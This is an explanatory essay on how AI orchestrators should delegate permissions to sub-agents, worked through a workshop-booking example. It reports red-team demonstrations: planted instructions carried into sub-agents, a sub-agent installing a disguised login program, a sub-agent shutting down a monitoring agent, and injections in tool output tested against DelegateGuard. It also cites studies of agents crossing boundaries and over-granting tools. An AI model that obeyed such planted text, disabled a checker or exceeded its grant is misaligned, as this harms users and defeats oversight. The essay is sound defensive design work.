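Cai and colleagues used a harmless rule to show that a sub-agent can inherit instructions from the agent that starts it. They told OpenClaw's main agent to read out a certain file whenever a user wrote "popcorn". Then they had it start a sub-agent to tell jokes about history. When a user wrote "popcorn" to the sub-agent, it read out the file, although nobody had given it the rule directly.

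The test doesn't establish their conclusion that a sub-agent inherits its parent's whole behavioural context. OpenClaw also loads shared instruction files into sub-agents, and they say the model itself decides whether to keep something in the conversation or write it to a file, so the rule could have travelled by either path. Knowing which one matters all the more because OpenClaw's *Session tools*, in a June 2026 version, describes a new sub-agent's session as "isolated". Either way, the sub-agent received an instruction it had no use for, but where a developer would have to fix the problem depends on the path.

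The version of OpenClaw that Cai and colleagues tested gave sub-agents every tool by default except four for managing sessions. The rest included file access, web browsing, shell commands and all installed plugins. A sub-agent that inherited a planted instruction would therefore probably be able to carry it out.

In the researchers' test, a sub-agent started for an unrelated purpose followed instructions to set up a disguised program that would run at every login. OpenClaw didn't block any of the steps or ask for confirmation. But the researchers had switched on command-line access themselves, so the test doesn't show that a default installation would allow the same thing.

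**Stopping other agents.** Cai and colleagues also ran two sub-agents side by side, one reporting the price of Bitcoin and the other tracking it. When the researchers told the first sub-agent to stop the second, it did, though only the parent agent of both should have been able to. An attacker could use this to remove an agent that checks the others. If the workshop had a fifth sub-agent that compared payments with invoices, a misled catering sub-agent might switch it off.

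All of this evidence is proof-of-concept. Cai and colleagues describe individual demonstrations on OpenClaw 3.13 but give no success rates, so their results don't show how reliably the attacks work. They reproduced the core behaviour with models from five other vendors, which supports their view that the weakness lies in the framework, but they give no counts for those tests either.

The evidence on the other two frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, is thinner still, because Cai and colleagues compared their designs without running the same demonstrations. Both frameworks start each sub-agent for a single task, from a prompt written for its role, so contamination spreads only through what the parent passes on. Neither enforces a link between a sub-agent's role and its tools, although Hermes asks the user to confirm commands that contain certain keywords. Cai and colleagues attribute the lower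 risk more to missing features than to deliberate security design. If so, the risk could rise as the products add features.

The details of OpenClaw's default have changed since then. According to a September 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy*, OpenClaw first applies the same tool policy to a sub-agent as to its parent or the agent it is modelled on. It then always removes a fixed list of tools, including those for scheduling jobs and sending messages to other sessions. If the sub-agent requests further work, its inherited restrictions still apply.

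The list of removed tools is longer than the four in the paper, but most of the tools on it concern coordination between agents. OpenClaw still creates a sub-agent's tool set by removing tools from another agent's set, so the invitations sub-agent would presumably have access to a payment plugin unless an administrator had denied it.

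## Choosing between no delegation, inheritance and a separate mandate

The decision whether a parent agent may delegate a job at all comes before any decision about which inherited tools to remove from its sub-agent. There are three options. With no delegation, the parent does the work itself or goes back to its principal. With inheritance, it may start a sub-agent that acts with the parent's permissions. With a separate mandate, the sub-agent gets explicit permissions for one task, usually much narrower than the parent's.

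No delegation is the best default, but it is often the wrong final choice. Inheritance suits a fairly narrow set of cases. Most sub-agents that deal with outsiders or money, including all four in the workshop, need a separate mandate.

### The case for no delegation

The employee chose only the orchestrator. She may have picked it because her employer had vetted the product, and she may have told it to ask before paying a deposit. A sub-agent could run on a different model, lack that instruction or belong to another company, and she has agreed to none of this. Until someone decides whether the orchestrator may pass on her card, it is safest to assume that it may not. If that assumption is wrong, she spends a minute answering a question, whereas a mistaken hand-over could cost her 6,000 euros.

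The Latin legal maxim for this is *delegatus non potest delegare*, meaning a delegate may not delegate. Courts have applied it mainly to public bodies. In *Vine v National Dock Labour Board*, the House of Lords held that a board with a statutory power to dismiss dock workers could not leave the decision to a committee. Modern governments could hardly function if courts always took the maxim literally. An Australian High Court judge observed that nobody expects a department head to perform personally every duty carried out in his name.

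Catholic canon law has a more graded version. Roughly, someone who holds a delegated power for all cases may pass on individual cases, but someone who holds it for one particular act needs express permission to pass it on. A power that has already been passed down twice can't be passed on again unless the delegator expressly allows it. Under these rules, the workshop orchestrator could hand out single jobs because it has the whole event to organise, but the catering sub-agent couldn't hand on the catering without express permission.

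The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of the law on people who act for others, is the usual reference for private dealings in the United States. Section 3.15 defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to perform functions that the agent has agreed to perform for its principal. The agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so, and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct.

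Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done, so permission to use sub-agents can be implied. The employee has arguably agreed to sub-agents if she sets up a product that shows them at work, but probably hasn't if they run out of sight. Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of the principal's own conduct. If the employee told the caterer that her assistant would handle everything, the caterer might be able to hold her to the catering sub-agent's order even though she never allowed the orchestrator to use sub-agents.

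All this applies to AI agents only by analogy. Kleinberger (2011) notes that an individual or an organisation can be an agent in law, but a machine or computer program cannot, even when it serves as an intermediary. The analogy is weakest on responsibility. A human agent who appoints a careless subagent has to answer for it, which is a reason to choose carefully. An orchestrator can't compensate anyone. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues hold that an AI agent can never be the responsible party (*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation). Responsibility has to fall on whoever gave it the task, or on the supplier of the agent or the model. Since the orchestrator can't answer for its sub-agents, it should need clearer permission to use them than a human agent would.

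Delegation also takes effort. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposed framework from Google DeepMind, includes the work of negotiating a hand-over, checking the result and reasoning about both. It suggests a "complexity floor", below which short, predictable tasks of little importance don't justify the full procedure. For example, an orchestrator that already has a venue's page open doesn't need a sub-agent to find out whether the building has a lift.

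Long delegation chains add a risk of misunderstanding. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without much thought. Current models have a wide zone because they generally comply with any request that doesn't trigger a safety filter. A small error in the orchestrator's brief can therefore pass from agent to agent without any of them flagging it.

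But no delegation leaves every permission in one place. Without sub-agents, the orchestrator has to read forty venue websites itself while it has access to the employee's mail and card. A sub-agent that can only search the web would be much safer. No delegation is the right default until someone decides whether to allow it, but allowing it may be the better choice.

### A flag or a number

In the 1990s, the designers of SPKI, a digital certificate scheme, had to decide how a grant should restrict further delegation. An SPKI certificate specifies what the holder of a cryptographic key may do, instead of who the holder is. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) records the designers' reasoning. The working group split into three camps. One wanted no control over further delegation, another wanted a yes-or-no flag, and the third wanted a number that set how many levels could follow.

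Supporters of the flag gave the example of the US Commerce Department, which might hold a key that can declare encryption software fit for export. The department could pass that right to manufacturers with which it had a legal agreement, but it wouldn't want them to pass it on to companies without one.

The group first designed a numeric limit on delegation depth but chose the flag instead, for two reasons. Nobody could predict the right depth, because a user might always need one more level, for instance to give a laptop a temporary key. A depth limit also does little to contain a permission when each holder can pass it to any number of others.

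The argument about prediction is weaker for AI agents because the same software often starts all the agents in a system and can count the levels. The person who sets up the workshop can also see that one or two levels are enough. The argument about width still holds, since an orchestrator restricted to one level could start 50 sub-agents. A depth limit therefore needs to be combined with a limit on the total number of agents.

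A flag also gives the person at the top less control than a number does. Ellison describes a firewall for the US Defense Department in which the Secretary of Defense gives subordinates the right to delegate access, they do the same for theirs, and eventually an enlisted man receives permission to use one protocol but not to pass it on. Each delegator decides whether the next person may delegate, which is sensible in an army, where the people in between know their own staff. In the workshop, a flag would let the orchestrator decide the length of the chain, whereas a number would let the employee set it herself.

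Five years later, an internet standard offered several of these choices in one format. Tuecke, Welch and colleagues (2004) wrote the standard, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Proxy Certificate Profile*, for grids, which were networks of computers that research groups shared. In their example, an engineer named Steve wants a service to move large files overnight while his laptop is offline. He uses his smartcard once to create a proxy certificate, a short-lived credential with its own key. His program then delegates to the service, which inherits his privileges and can log in to the storage machines as him.

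Tuecke and colleagues then ask what happens if an attacker takes over the service. With full inheritance, the attacker could do everything Steve can. Steve can limit the damage by giving the service a restricted proxy that only lets it read the source files and write the destination files. The attacker could then copy the sources and write bogus files in place of the real ones, but couldn't change the sources, access Steve's other files or start jobs in his name.

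A proxy can also have a unique identity and none of Steve's rights, and then receive its own rights from him or from a third party. The format also includes a limit on how many further proxies may follow. Programmers could already use inheritance, restricted grants, independent identities and bans on further delegation more than twenty years ago. Current agent products could have copied these options, but in many of them sub-agents inherit rights by default.

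### Whether a ban can work

Advocates of capabilities, the unforgeable references that Hardy proposed, object to limits on delegation in general. One of them, the security researcher Alan Karp, edited the draft by Bucci and colleagues, which treats a ban on further delegation as an "anti-pattern", a common remedy that makes things worse. The holder of a permission can get round the ban by sharing the credential or by making someone else's request as if it were the holder's own, and in both cases the log shows the wrong party.

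In one of their examples, Alice lets Bob query and update some data but asks him not to delegate. Bob wants to run a program that only needs to query. If he could delegate, he would give it only that permission. Since he can't, he gives it his own secret. The program then has more access than it would have had through delegation, because it can also update the data and perhaps use whatever else the secret unlocks. The log also attributes the program's requests to Bob.

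Ellison reports the same objection from those who wanted no control over delegation. The working group found it logically appealing, but assumed that people would value their private keys too much to lend them, or that hardware would stop anyone copying the key. A user could still sign requests for other people, though the lack of a network connection might make this difficult.

Self-interest does not protect a credential held by an AI agent. Bucci and colleagues doubt that agents can keep a secret from someone with a clever enough prompt. They also expect agents to share credentials more readily than people do, because threats of punishment are unlikely to deter them. Locking keys away and withholding connections are more promising, since neither depends on how the agent behaves.

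They also answer much of the objection. Unlike Bob, who can ring Carol whenever he likes, a sub-agent can reach another agent only through the software and connections it has. Starting a child is normally a tool call, and if the harness blocks that call, there is no child to receive a credential or have its requests relayed. A ban enforced at that point is therefore much stronger than one written in a brief or in a certificate that the holder can lend to anyone.

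A sub-agent that is barred from starting other agents may still have ways to delegate. One with a shell might start another agent from the command line, and one with unrestricted web access could paste its task into a public chatbot. If it can message the other sub-agents, it can ask them to act. If it can read a key, it can send the key to anyone it can write to. The ban's effectiveness therefore depends on the limits on shells, connections and readable credentials. How much a gap matters depends on what the sub-agent has access to. The venue-research sub-agent has to use the web, but the risk is smaller because it has no card or guest list to pass on.

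Bucci and colleagues concede that the most restrictive environments can prevent sharing and relaying, and they describe a proposal by Karp that comes close to such an environment. An Agent Policy Enforcer, an ordinary program rather than a model, would keep all the secrets. The agent would have to ask the enforcer to use a secret on its behalf, and the enforcer could refuse. In the extreme version, the agent could communicate with other agents and services only through the enforcer. The proposal is still an idea for a prototype, but it shows that even critics of bans see a technical way to enforce limits.

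The objection is still a good reason to provide an alternative. Bob shared his secret because he had a legitimate need and no approved way to meet it. If the booking sub-agent needs a price checked, it should be able to ask the orchestrator, which can start a price checker with its own small mandate. The booking sub-agent then has less reason to try to get around the ban, and the log records which agent checked the price.

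### When inheritance is enough

Suppose the venue-research sub-agent has only web search and a few facts about the event, and divides the forty websites between two readers. Each reader needs exactly what its parent has. Writing a separate mandate for each would take time and produce two copies of the parent's.

Inheritance may be enough when the parent and child share a sandbox, a task and a trust level. If they run in the same sandbox under the same user account, giving the child a narrower grant may protect very little, because one process can often read the other's files and keys. If they work on the same task, the child will inherit few permissions it doesn't need. They share a trust level if the same organisation runs both, their models are about equally reliable and they read the same kind of material. The two readers meet all three conditions.

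A narrow mandate also has drawbacks that defenders of least privilege can easily overlook. Bucci and colleagues describe a cautious user who gives an agent very few permissions, so the agent keeps asking for more. The user soon clicks OK without thinking, and finally grants a great many permissions to stop the interruptions. A mandate that starts slightly too tight may therefore leave the agent with more access than sensible inheritance would have given it.

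Reusing existing rights can save a lot of work. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that nobody can list in advance every operation an agent might need. They would let an employee's assistant inherit her access to documents, so that her company doesn't have to write separate document rules for agents. Tomašev and colleagues would also give agents standing permissions for routine work if the stakes are low and the effects are easy to reverse. Both arguments are stronger for reading project files than for paying deposits.

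The risk of inheritance depends mostly on how much the parent can access. Two readers that inherit only web search can do little harm, but if they also inherit the orchestrator's mail, files and card, they can do as much harm as the orchestrator. Inheritance is therefore safest below an agent that already has a narrow mandate. Even there, the readers should start from a short brief rather than a copy of the parent's conversation, which could contain planted instructions.

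### When a child needs its own mandate

A sub-agent needs its own mandate if it reads untrusted material that its parent doesn't, spends money, or belongs to someone else.

**Untrusted material.** A separate mandate limits the venue-research sub-agent to searching the web and reporting back. If a venue's website contains a planted instruction, the agent that reads it has no payment card.

**Money and other lasting effects.** Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the features of a task that should affect how it is delegated. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending one to an outsider, making a trade or deleting a database is not. For high-stakes work, they would grant permissions only when the agent needs them and only for as long as the task lasts, with a person's approval where appropriate. By this standard, the invitations deserve nearly as much care as the deposit, because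 nobody can recall 20 emails that give the wrong date.

**Someone else's agent.** The caterer may offer an ordering agent that the catering sub-agent can call. The employee can't inspect its instructions, and it works for a business that would presumably welcome a larger order. It may also call its suppliers' agents. Tomašev and colleagues describe such a chain, in which A delegates to B and B to C. A may have no agreement with C, and B may not want A to know who its supplier is. They propose that B monitor C and send A a signed report, which helps only if A can rely on B's checking. For a lunch order, it is simpler to withhold from the caterer's agent anything its suppliers shouldn't see, such as the names of guests with allergies.

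Tomašev and colleagues go further and would never let an agent pass on all its authority, only the "strict subset" of resources that the sub-task requires. Taken literally, this would forbid even the two venue readers, because they need everything their parent has. A more sensible rule is to give a child no more than its task requires, which is usually less than the parent has but occasionally the same.

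### Types of delegation and the right to grant

Inheritance and a separate mandate are broad categories. Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, distinguish six types of delegation, and a system can often combine them.

| Type | What it allows | In the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The agent acts for the delegator without constraints | The orchestrator uses everything the employee can use |
| Scoped | Only some of the delegator's actions or resources | The invitations sub-agent reads the guest list and no other file |
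| Conditional | Action only while a condition holds | The booking sub-agent pays only if the venue has confirmed the date |
| Depth-bounded | Up to K further hand-overs, with none if K = 0 | The booking sub-agent has K = 0 |
| Temporal | Action only within a set period | The catering sub-agent can order until Friday |
| Group | Action only if several principals approve | A deposit needs both the employee and her manager |

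Full delegation corresponds to inheritance, and a delegation depth of zero bans further delegation. A separate mandate would typically combine a scope, a time limit and perhaps a condition. Ibrahim and Li equate full delegation with classical impersonation, so it fits awkwardly with their requirement that agents should have their own identity and not impersonate users.

Their system stores people, agents, resources and delegations as a graph and consults it at every request. For a resource *o*, let *H*(*o*) be the people who may view it. Let *D*(*o*) be the agents that a chain of delegations connects to any of those people, and *S*(*o*) the agents with an active session in the scope that contains *o*, such as a project or department. The set of those who can view *o* is then

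*V*(*o*) = *H*(*o*) ∪ (*S*(*o*) ∩ *D*(*o*)).

A person needs only the usual permission, but an agent needs both a delegation from someone who has that permission and a session in the right scope. In Ibrahim and Li's example, Bob may view a folder that belongs to the engineering scope. He delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent has a session in that scope, so it can open the folder. The agent drops out of *D*(*o*) when the hour ends, or out of *S*(*o*) if someone removes its session from the scope. Either way, it loses access without anyone having to change the folder's rules.

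This restricts sub-agents less than it may seem to. If Bob's agent delegates to a sub-agent without conditions, the chain from Bob continues, so the sub-agent belongs to *D*(*o*) for everything Bob may view. Only its scope limits which of his files it can access, so a sub-agent that runs in its parent's scope has in effect inherited the parent's access. Ibrahim and Li let each system's designer define what counts as a narrower grant. A depth limit and group approval also need additions to the basic model, such as a separate relation for each level of the chain.

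Whoever writes the grants also has to decide who may issue them. Tomašev and colleagues propose "meta-permissions", which determine which permissions an agent may grant to others. An agent may do a task well but be unable to judge whether another agent would. The booking sub-agent, for example, can probably pay a deposit correctly, but that doesn't qualify it to choose a stranger's agent to do so. If an agent without enough judgement tries to delegate, an outside verifier would check the proposal and approve the transfer of permissions.

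A system can easily let an agent use a permission without letting it grant that permission to others. The reverse, letting an agent grant a permission but not use it, is much less useful. Ellison's group considered this for SPKI and saw no benefit, because a delegator could always create a second key and grant the permission to that key. Similarly, an orchestrator that has no card but may issue payment mandates freely can start a sub-agent and tell it what to pay.

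Taking the card away from the orchestrator therefore achieves little unless somebody else checks the payment mandates it issues. In the workshop, the employee could do this by approving the payee and the sum before any sub-agent received the right to pay. The orchestrator would still issue the mandates for web search and catering enquiries on its own.

### Deciding for the workshop

The choice comes down to four questions, which the person setting up the agents can ask about each job in turn.

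1. May the parent hand this job over? If neither the principal nor the operator has allowed it, the parent does the job itself or asks. It should also keep any job that is too small to be worth a brief.
2. Will the child read untrusted material that its parent doesn't, spend money, do anything else that is hard to undo, or belong to someone else? If so, it gets a separate mandate.
3. If not, does it share its parent's sandbox, task and trust level? If it does, it can inherit. If it doesn't, it gets a separate mandate.
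4. May the child use further agents? The answer is no unless somebody can already name the job they would do.

The employee asked the orchestrator to organise a whole event, so she has arguably allowed it to delegate parts of the work. She should still confirm this once, after seeing the four jobs. She keeps the choice of venue because the shortlist will come from an agent that has read the venues' own advertising.

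| Sub-agent | Option | Main reason | Further agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue research | Separate mandate | It reads dozens of strangers' websites | Two readers, which inherit its web search |
| Venue booking | Separate mandate, with her approval of the deposit | It spends money that may be hard to get back | None |
| Catering | Separate mandate, with her approval of the order | It spends money and deals with another business | Only the caterer's ordering agent, which receives the order and nothing else |
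| Invitations | Separate mandate | It sends mail that nobody can recall and reads replies from guests | None |

In Ibrahim and Li's notation, the orchestrator needs K = 2, since two of its sub-agents may use agents of their own. Those two, venue research and catering, get K = 1, while booking and invitations get K = 0. The two readers and the caterer's agent also get K = 0, but the employee can enforce that only for the readers. The caterer's agent runs on the caterer's software, so she can't control which agents it starts and has to rely on the content of the order for protection.

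The booking is the hardest case to decide. A sub-agent saves the employee some correspondence with the venue, but she could pay the deposit herself in a few minutes. If her software can restrict the payment tool to one payee and one sum, a separate mandate is reasonable. If the tool accepts any account and any amount, she should let the sub-agent agree the terms, but leave the card out of its mandate and pay the deposit herself.

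## Writing a mandate for each sub-agent

Suppose the employee has chosen a venue called Harbour House, which will hold the room until Friday in return for a deposit. The booking sub-agent now needs a mandate to pay the deposit.

### The fields

The instruction "Book the venue" gives a model a goal but leaves it to work out which actions the instruction covers. Surapani and colleagues propose an "authorization envelope", a structured record that limits a task's operations, objects, recipients, time window and delegation depth. They find that permissions in OAuth, the usual web standard for letting one program use another's data, cover only some of these limits. A permission such as `files.read` doesn't specify which documents matter, how often the agent may read them or that access ends with the task.

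The table gives a vague and a precise version of each field in the booking mandate.

| Field | Too vague | Precise enough | What the vague version lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | The workshop agents | This run of the booking sub-agent | The catering sub-agent pays the deposit again |
| Principal | The company | The employee | Payments above her own spending limit |
| Purpose | Handle the venue | Book Harbour House for 12 March | Hiring a second room |
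| Operations | Manage the booking | Read the terms, exchange mail with the venue, pay the deposit | Cancelling the booking |
| Resources | The workshop folder | The file with Harbour House's terms | Reading the guest list |
| Recipients | The venue | The mail address and payment account that the employee has confirmed | Paying an account named in a forged email |
| Expiry | When the job is done | Friday at 17:00, or on payment if that comes first | A payment weeks later |
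| Ceilings | Stay within budget | One payment of at most 1,000 euros | Spending all 6,000 euros |
| Right to delegate | Get help if needed | None | Starting an agent that nobody chose |
| If the mandate is too narrow | Use your judgement | Stop and ask the orchestrator | Looking for another way to pay |

The holder of a mandate has to be a single agent. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) criticises coding agents that apply one policy to a whole task, because such a policy can't give two agents different authority.

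Recipients are easy to leave out of a mandate because many permission systems can't specify them. According to *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a typical permission can let an agent call a transfer function but can't limit it to sending 100 dollars to Bob. A newer standard, Rich Authorization Requests, can include the payee and the sum, but each call then needs its own permission, which is almost like asking the user to confirm every step. That is acceptable for one deposit, but the invitations sub-agent should have a single permission that covers all 20 guests.

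Purpose is the hardest field to check. Software can compare a payee or a sum with a record, but it can't reliably determine whether an email to Harbour House concerns the booking. The purpose field mainly helps people who review the mandate or read the log, so the mandate has to restrict the sub-agent mostly through its other fields.

When a field in the mandate is vague, the agent has to guess. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of coding agent and model on underspecified instructions. The agents mostly carried on instead of failing, and between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. Hints that an action could do widespread damage made the agents only slightly less likely to take it. The study didn't test mandates, but "stay within budget" leaves the same kind of gap in a mandate as in an instruction.

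Anything the mandate omits should be forbidden. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted access to depend on permission, so that "the default situation is lack of access". *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), which quotes them, finds that coding agents routinely grant access by default. In Claude Code, for example, omitting the tool list grants every available tool.

### The intersection rule

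A mandate can't grant more than three other parties allow. Let *P* be what the parent may pass on, *R* what the child's role allows and *U* what the user may do. The child's effective permissions are at most

*E* = *P* ∩ *R* ∩ *U*.

If no user is involved, as with a nightly clean-up job, *U* drops out and the role has to provide more of the restriction.

In the workshop, *P* and *U* are the same for every sub-agent:

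- *P* = {read the venue's terms, exchange mail with venues, pay Harbour House up to 1,500 euros, read the guest list, exchange mail with the 20 guests}
- *U* = {read the venue's terms, read the guest list, exchange mail with anyone, pay suppliers up to 1,000 euros}

The employer's administrators have written a role for each kind of sub-agent. For the venue booker:

- *R* = {read the venue's terms, exchange mail with venues, pay venues up to 2,000 euros, sign hire contracts}
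- *E* = {read the venue's terms, exchange mail with venues, pay Harbour House up to 1,000 euros}

The booker's mandate takes the payee from the orchestrator's permission and the sum from the employee's, because each is the narrowest of the three on that point. The booker can't sign contracts, because only its role allows that. It also can't read the guest list, because its role doesn't include that right, although both the orchestrator and the employee have it.

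For the invitations sub-agent:

- *R* = {read guest lists, exchange mail with people on them, look up private phone numbers}
- *E* = {read the guest list, exchange mail with the 20 guests}

It has no payment permission, so a guest who asks for a train refund won't get one from this sub-agent.

The result is an upper bound on the mandate, which should often be narrower. The booker's *E* still includes mail to every venue, but its mandate allows mail only to Harbour House.

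To compute these sets, the software has to identify Harbour House as a venue and a 1,000-euro limit as tighter than a 1,500-euro one. Ibrahim and Li call this a semantic ordering and say it remains specific to each domain. Sums are easy to order, but it is less obvious whether "event correspondence" falls within "supplier correspondence", so someone has to define such terms in advance.

Red Hat has built a demonstration of the rule. A user named Bob may read finance and administration documents, and a summarising agent may read finance and engineering documents. When Bob uses the agent, it can read only finance documents and public ones. If the agent calls another agent, the software allows only the access that the user and every agent in the chain share. It refuses any request not made on behalf of a user. Because permissions are set by department, the agent could still read every finance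 document to answer a question about one invoice.

Prohibitions have to combine differently. *Bounded Agents* (2026) defines a scope as the permitted resources *R*, action types *A* and data classes *D*, plus a set *X* of pairs of actions that an agent may not combine. When one scope passes through another, the result is

(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

A sub-agent's mandate can only narrow the first three components and add to the list of prohibited pairs. If the employee forbids any agent to both read guests' replies and make payments, that ban applies to every sub-agent, even one whose role doesn't mention it. Keeping only the prohibitions that appear in both the employee's list and the role's would drop the ban.

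### DelegateGuard

The rule that a delegated grant may narrow the grant it came from but never widen it is called attenuation. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, turn it into conditions that a program can check. Their grant is a record

*G* = ⟨*h*, *p*, *L*, *O*, *S*, *d*, *r*⟩,

where *h* is the holder, *p* the purpose, *L* the labels of the data it may carry, *O* the operations, *S* the permitted destinations, *d* the remaining delegation depth and *r* a mark that shows whether someone has revoked the grant. The service that supplies the data attaches the labels. A mail service might, for instance, label every guest's address as private.

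A parent can create a child grant only if its own grant is still active and the new grant meets five conditions:

- its purpose is the parent's purpose or a part of it
- its data labels are a subset of the parent's
- its operations are a subset of the parent's
- its destinations are a subset of the parent's
- its delegation depth is strictly smaller

Only the depth has to shrink, so the venue-research sub-agent can give its two readers the same search permissions it has, but with depth 0 instead of 1.

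DelegateGuard also checks each action against the grant, outside the model, before a tool carries it out. To test this, Tran-Truong and colleagues built five office workflows, including summarizing a confidential contract and reviewing unpublished security flaws in code. They planted malicious instructions in tool output, shared memory or another agent's message, telling an agent to send data to an outsider, create a child agent with extra authority or carry on after someone had revoked its grant. This made 45 attacks, each paired with a harmless version of the task.

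DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 harmless actions. Tran-Truong and colleagues acknowledge that this only confirms that the program follows its own rules, because every attack was a request for something outside a valid grant.

The next test used real models. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked all of these actions. In a longer test, agents exchanged messages, received the reason for a refusal and could try once more. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without DelegateGuard and in 9 with it. All 45 harmless tasks still succeeded.

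All nine leaks came from the code-review workflow, in which the agent was supposed to post a comment that outsiders could read. DelegateGuard checks a message's holder, purpose, operation, labels and destination but not its content, so it treats a harmless comment and one that gives away the security flaw identically if those details match. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that every monitor of this kind has the same gap wherever an attacker can see what is sent to a permitted destination. The catering sub-agent has to send an order to the caterer, and no list of destinations would stop it from adding guests' names to the order form, so it is safer not to give it the names.

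In 26 attacks that mostly stayed within the grant, DelegateGuard and a plain list of permitted destinations each let data leak three times. A filter that searched outgoing text for the secret let nothing leak but blocked four of five legitimate messages. In ten further cases, an agent acted after its task had been cancelled or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, while the list allowed them.

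The most useful experiment for anyone who writes mandates changed only the original grant and kept the program the same. Adding one external destination for convenience let 30 of the 45 attacks succeed. Leaving out the permission to transmit blocked all 45 harmless tasks. DelegateGuard therefore depends heavily on a good original grant, which in these tests came from hand-made templates.

The main tests used small open models. A supporting check included two models of about 70 billion parameters, with leaks in 13% and 20% of runs. Neither included frontier models. The prototype omits expiry, and the grant has no field for money, so the grant could stop the booking sub-agent from paying a stranger but not from paying Harbour House 6,000 euros.

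### Who writes the mandate

A developer can write the permissions before anyone uses the system. *AgentCap* (2026) did this for a set of test tasks and froze the policy before running the tests. The policy recorded each tool's action, resource and permitted purposes, listed what an agent must look up before it may write anything, and ruled out dangerous combinations. People can review such a policy calmly, and an injected email can't change it. But *AgentCap* had descriptions of the users' tasks, whereas the developer of an office assistant doesn't know that someone will need to book Harbour House in March.

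A developer can test a draft mandate by removing one permission and running the task again, as *Aletheia* (2026) does. If the task still succeeds, it didn't need that permission. A failure is weaker evidence that the permission was needed, since the agent might have failed anyway. Even if either of two permissions can be removed alone, the task may fail when both are removed. For example, if the booking sub-agent can find the venue's terms in either a file or an email, it can lose access to one of them but not both.

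The employee knows better than any developer what she wants, but she may not be able to express it in the form the system requires. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) observes that existing systems define permissions mainly in developers' units, such as tools and their arguments. She can easily say that the caterer shouldn't learn who has an allergy, but turning that into rules for files and tools takes technical skill.

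The orchestrator can write the mandate at run time and name the exact file and payee. But an attacker who misleads the orchestrator with planted text can also influence the mandates it writes.

A separate policy service can choose permissions from the user's request without reading the rest of the orchestrator's context. *CAPMAS* (2026) trains a small text encoder, a model that turns text into numbers for comparison, to match requests with the permissions they need. On new requests involving services it had been trained on, the encoder selected exactly the right set about 91% of the time, in 17 milliseconds. When services change, developers can retrain it in about 100 minutes.

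An accuracy of 91% is good for a first draft, but if errors were independent, four sub-agents would all get exactly the right permissions only about 69% of the time. CAPMAS can narrow an excessive grant at later hand-overs, but narrowing doesn't add a missing permission.

The best arrangement divides the work among several parties. Developers and administrators write the roles, the orchestrator proposes a mandate for the task, and a policy service grants only the proposed permissions that both the role and the user's rights allow. The employee confirms new payees and outside recipients. The policy service can't remove an unnecessary permission if the role and the user's rights both allow it, so the quality of the proposal still matters.

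### How well models choose permissions

*ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model can manage sub-agents. Twelve models had to complete 41 scenarios in fields such as law, medicine and engineering. Each model could read only text and part of the workspace, so it had to create sub-agents for the rest and choose their tools and files. The sub-agent models stayed the same throughout, so differences in the results came from the managers.

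Xiong and colleagues divided the number of files each sub-agent used by the number it was allowed to use. Claude Fable 5 had the highest average of any manager, at 49.2%. Ten others averaged between 36.6% and 47.5%, and the weakest averaged 11.7%. Managers did better with tools. Sub-agents used roughly 70 to 80% of the tools they received from the more capable managers, and managers rarely gave a tool for changing files to a sub-agent that only had to read.

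The unused files didn't appear to improve the managers' success. But a sub-agent may need access to files it never opens, for example when it has to search a folder without knowing which document contains the answer, so a perfect score would be too strict a target. Each model also had only one run, so small differences between them mean little.

Models can also be too strict. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, from May 2026, asked models to write a file-by-file policy for 120 terminal tasks before doing them. The models often left out permissions they needed and granted others they didn't, so telling a model to grant less would probably cause more failures.

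General safety training may not stop models from using needlessly powerful tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* tested a method that trains models to refuse harmful requests. One model's harmfulness score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of needlessly powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

Training aimed at permissions has been more successful. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) used Agent Skills, which are packages of written instructions for agents. A skill describes the steps of a job, so a model can work out from it which files and tools each step needs. The researchers generated 4,413 examples of delegated work and kept the 2,871 that passed a check by a separate run of the model that produced them. They removed the step-by-step procedures before training, so the trained model had to infer the permissions from the task.

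On the ClawArena-Team tests, a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters improved on every relevant measure.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Granted files that sub-agents used | 35.4% | 59.5% |
| Granted tools that sub-agents used | 59.9% | 73.3% |
| Tasks completed | 45.0% | 56.6% |

In one task, three sub-agents had to check whether a boundary on a satellite image had really moved. The original model gave the image analyst an entire folder and three tools. The trained model gave it two images, one data file and only the reading tool. The trained model completed all five rounds, compared with four for the original.

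In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a much smaller model to limit its own use of authority. On tasks it had not seen before, the share it completed without using excess authority rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. These figures are for the selected training run, and the training depended on someone defining in advance what authority each task needed.

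Narrower permissions and better results can evidently go together. But about 40% of the files the trained Qwen model granted access to were never used, so its mandates still need an outside check.

### When the mandate is too narrow

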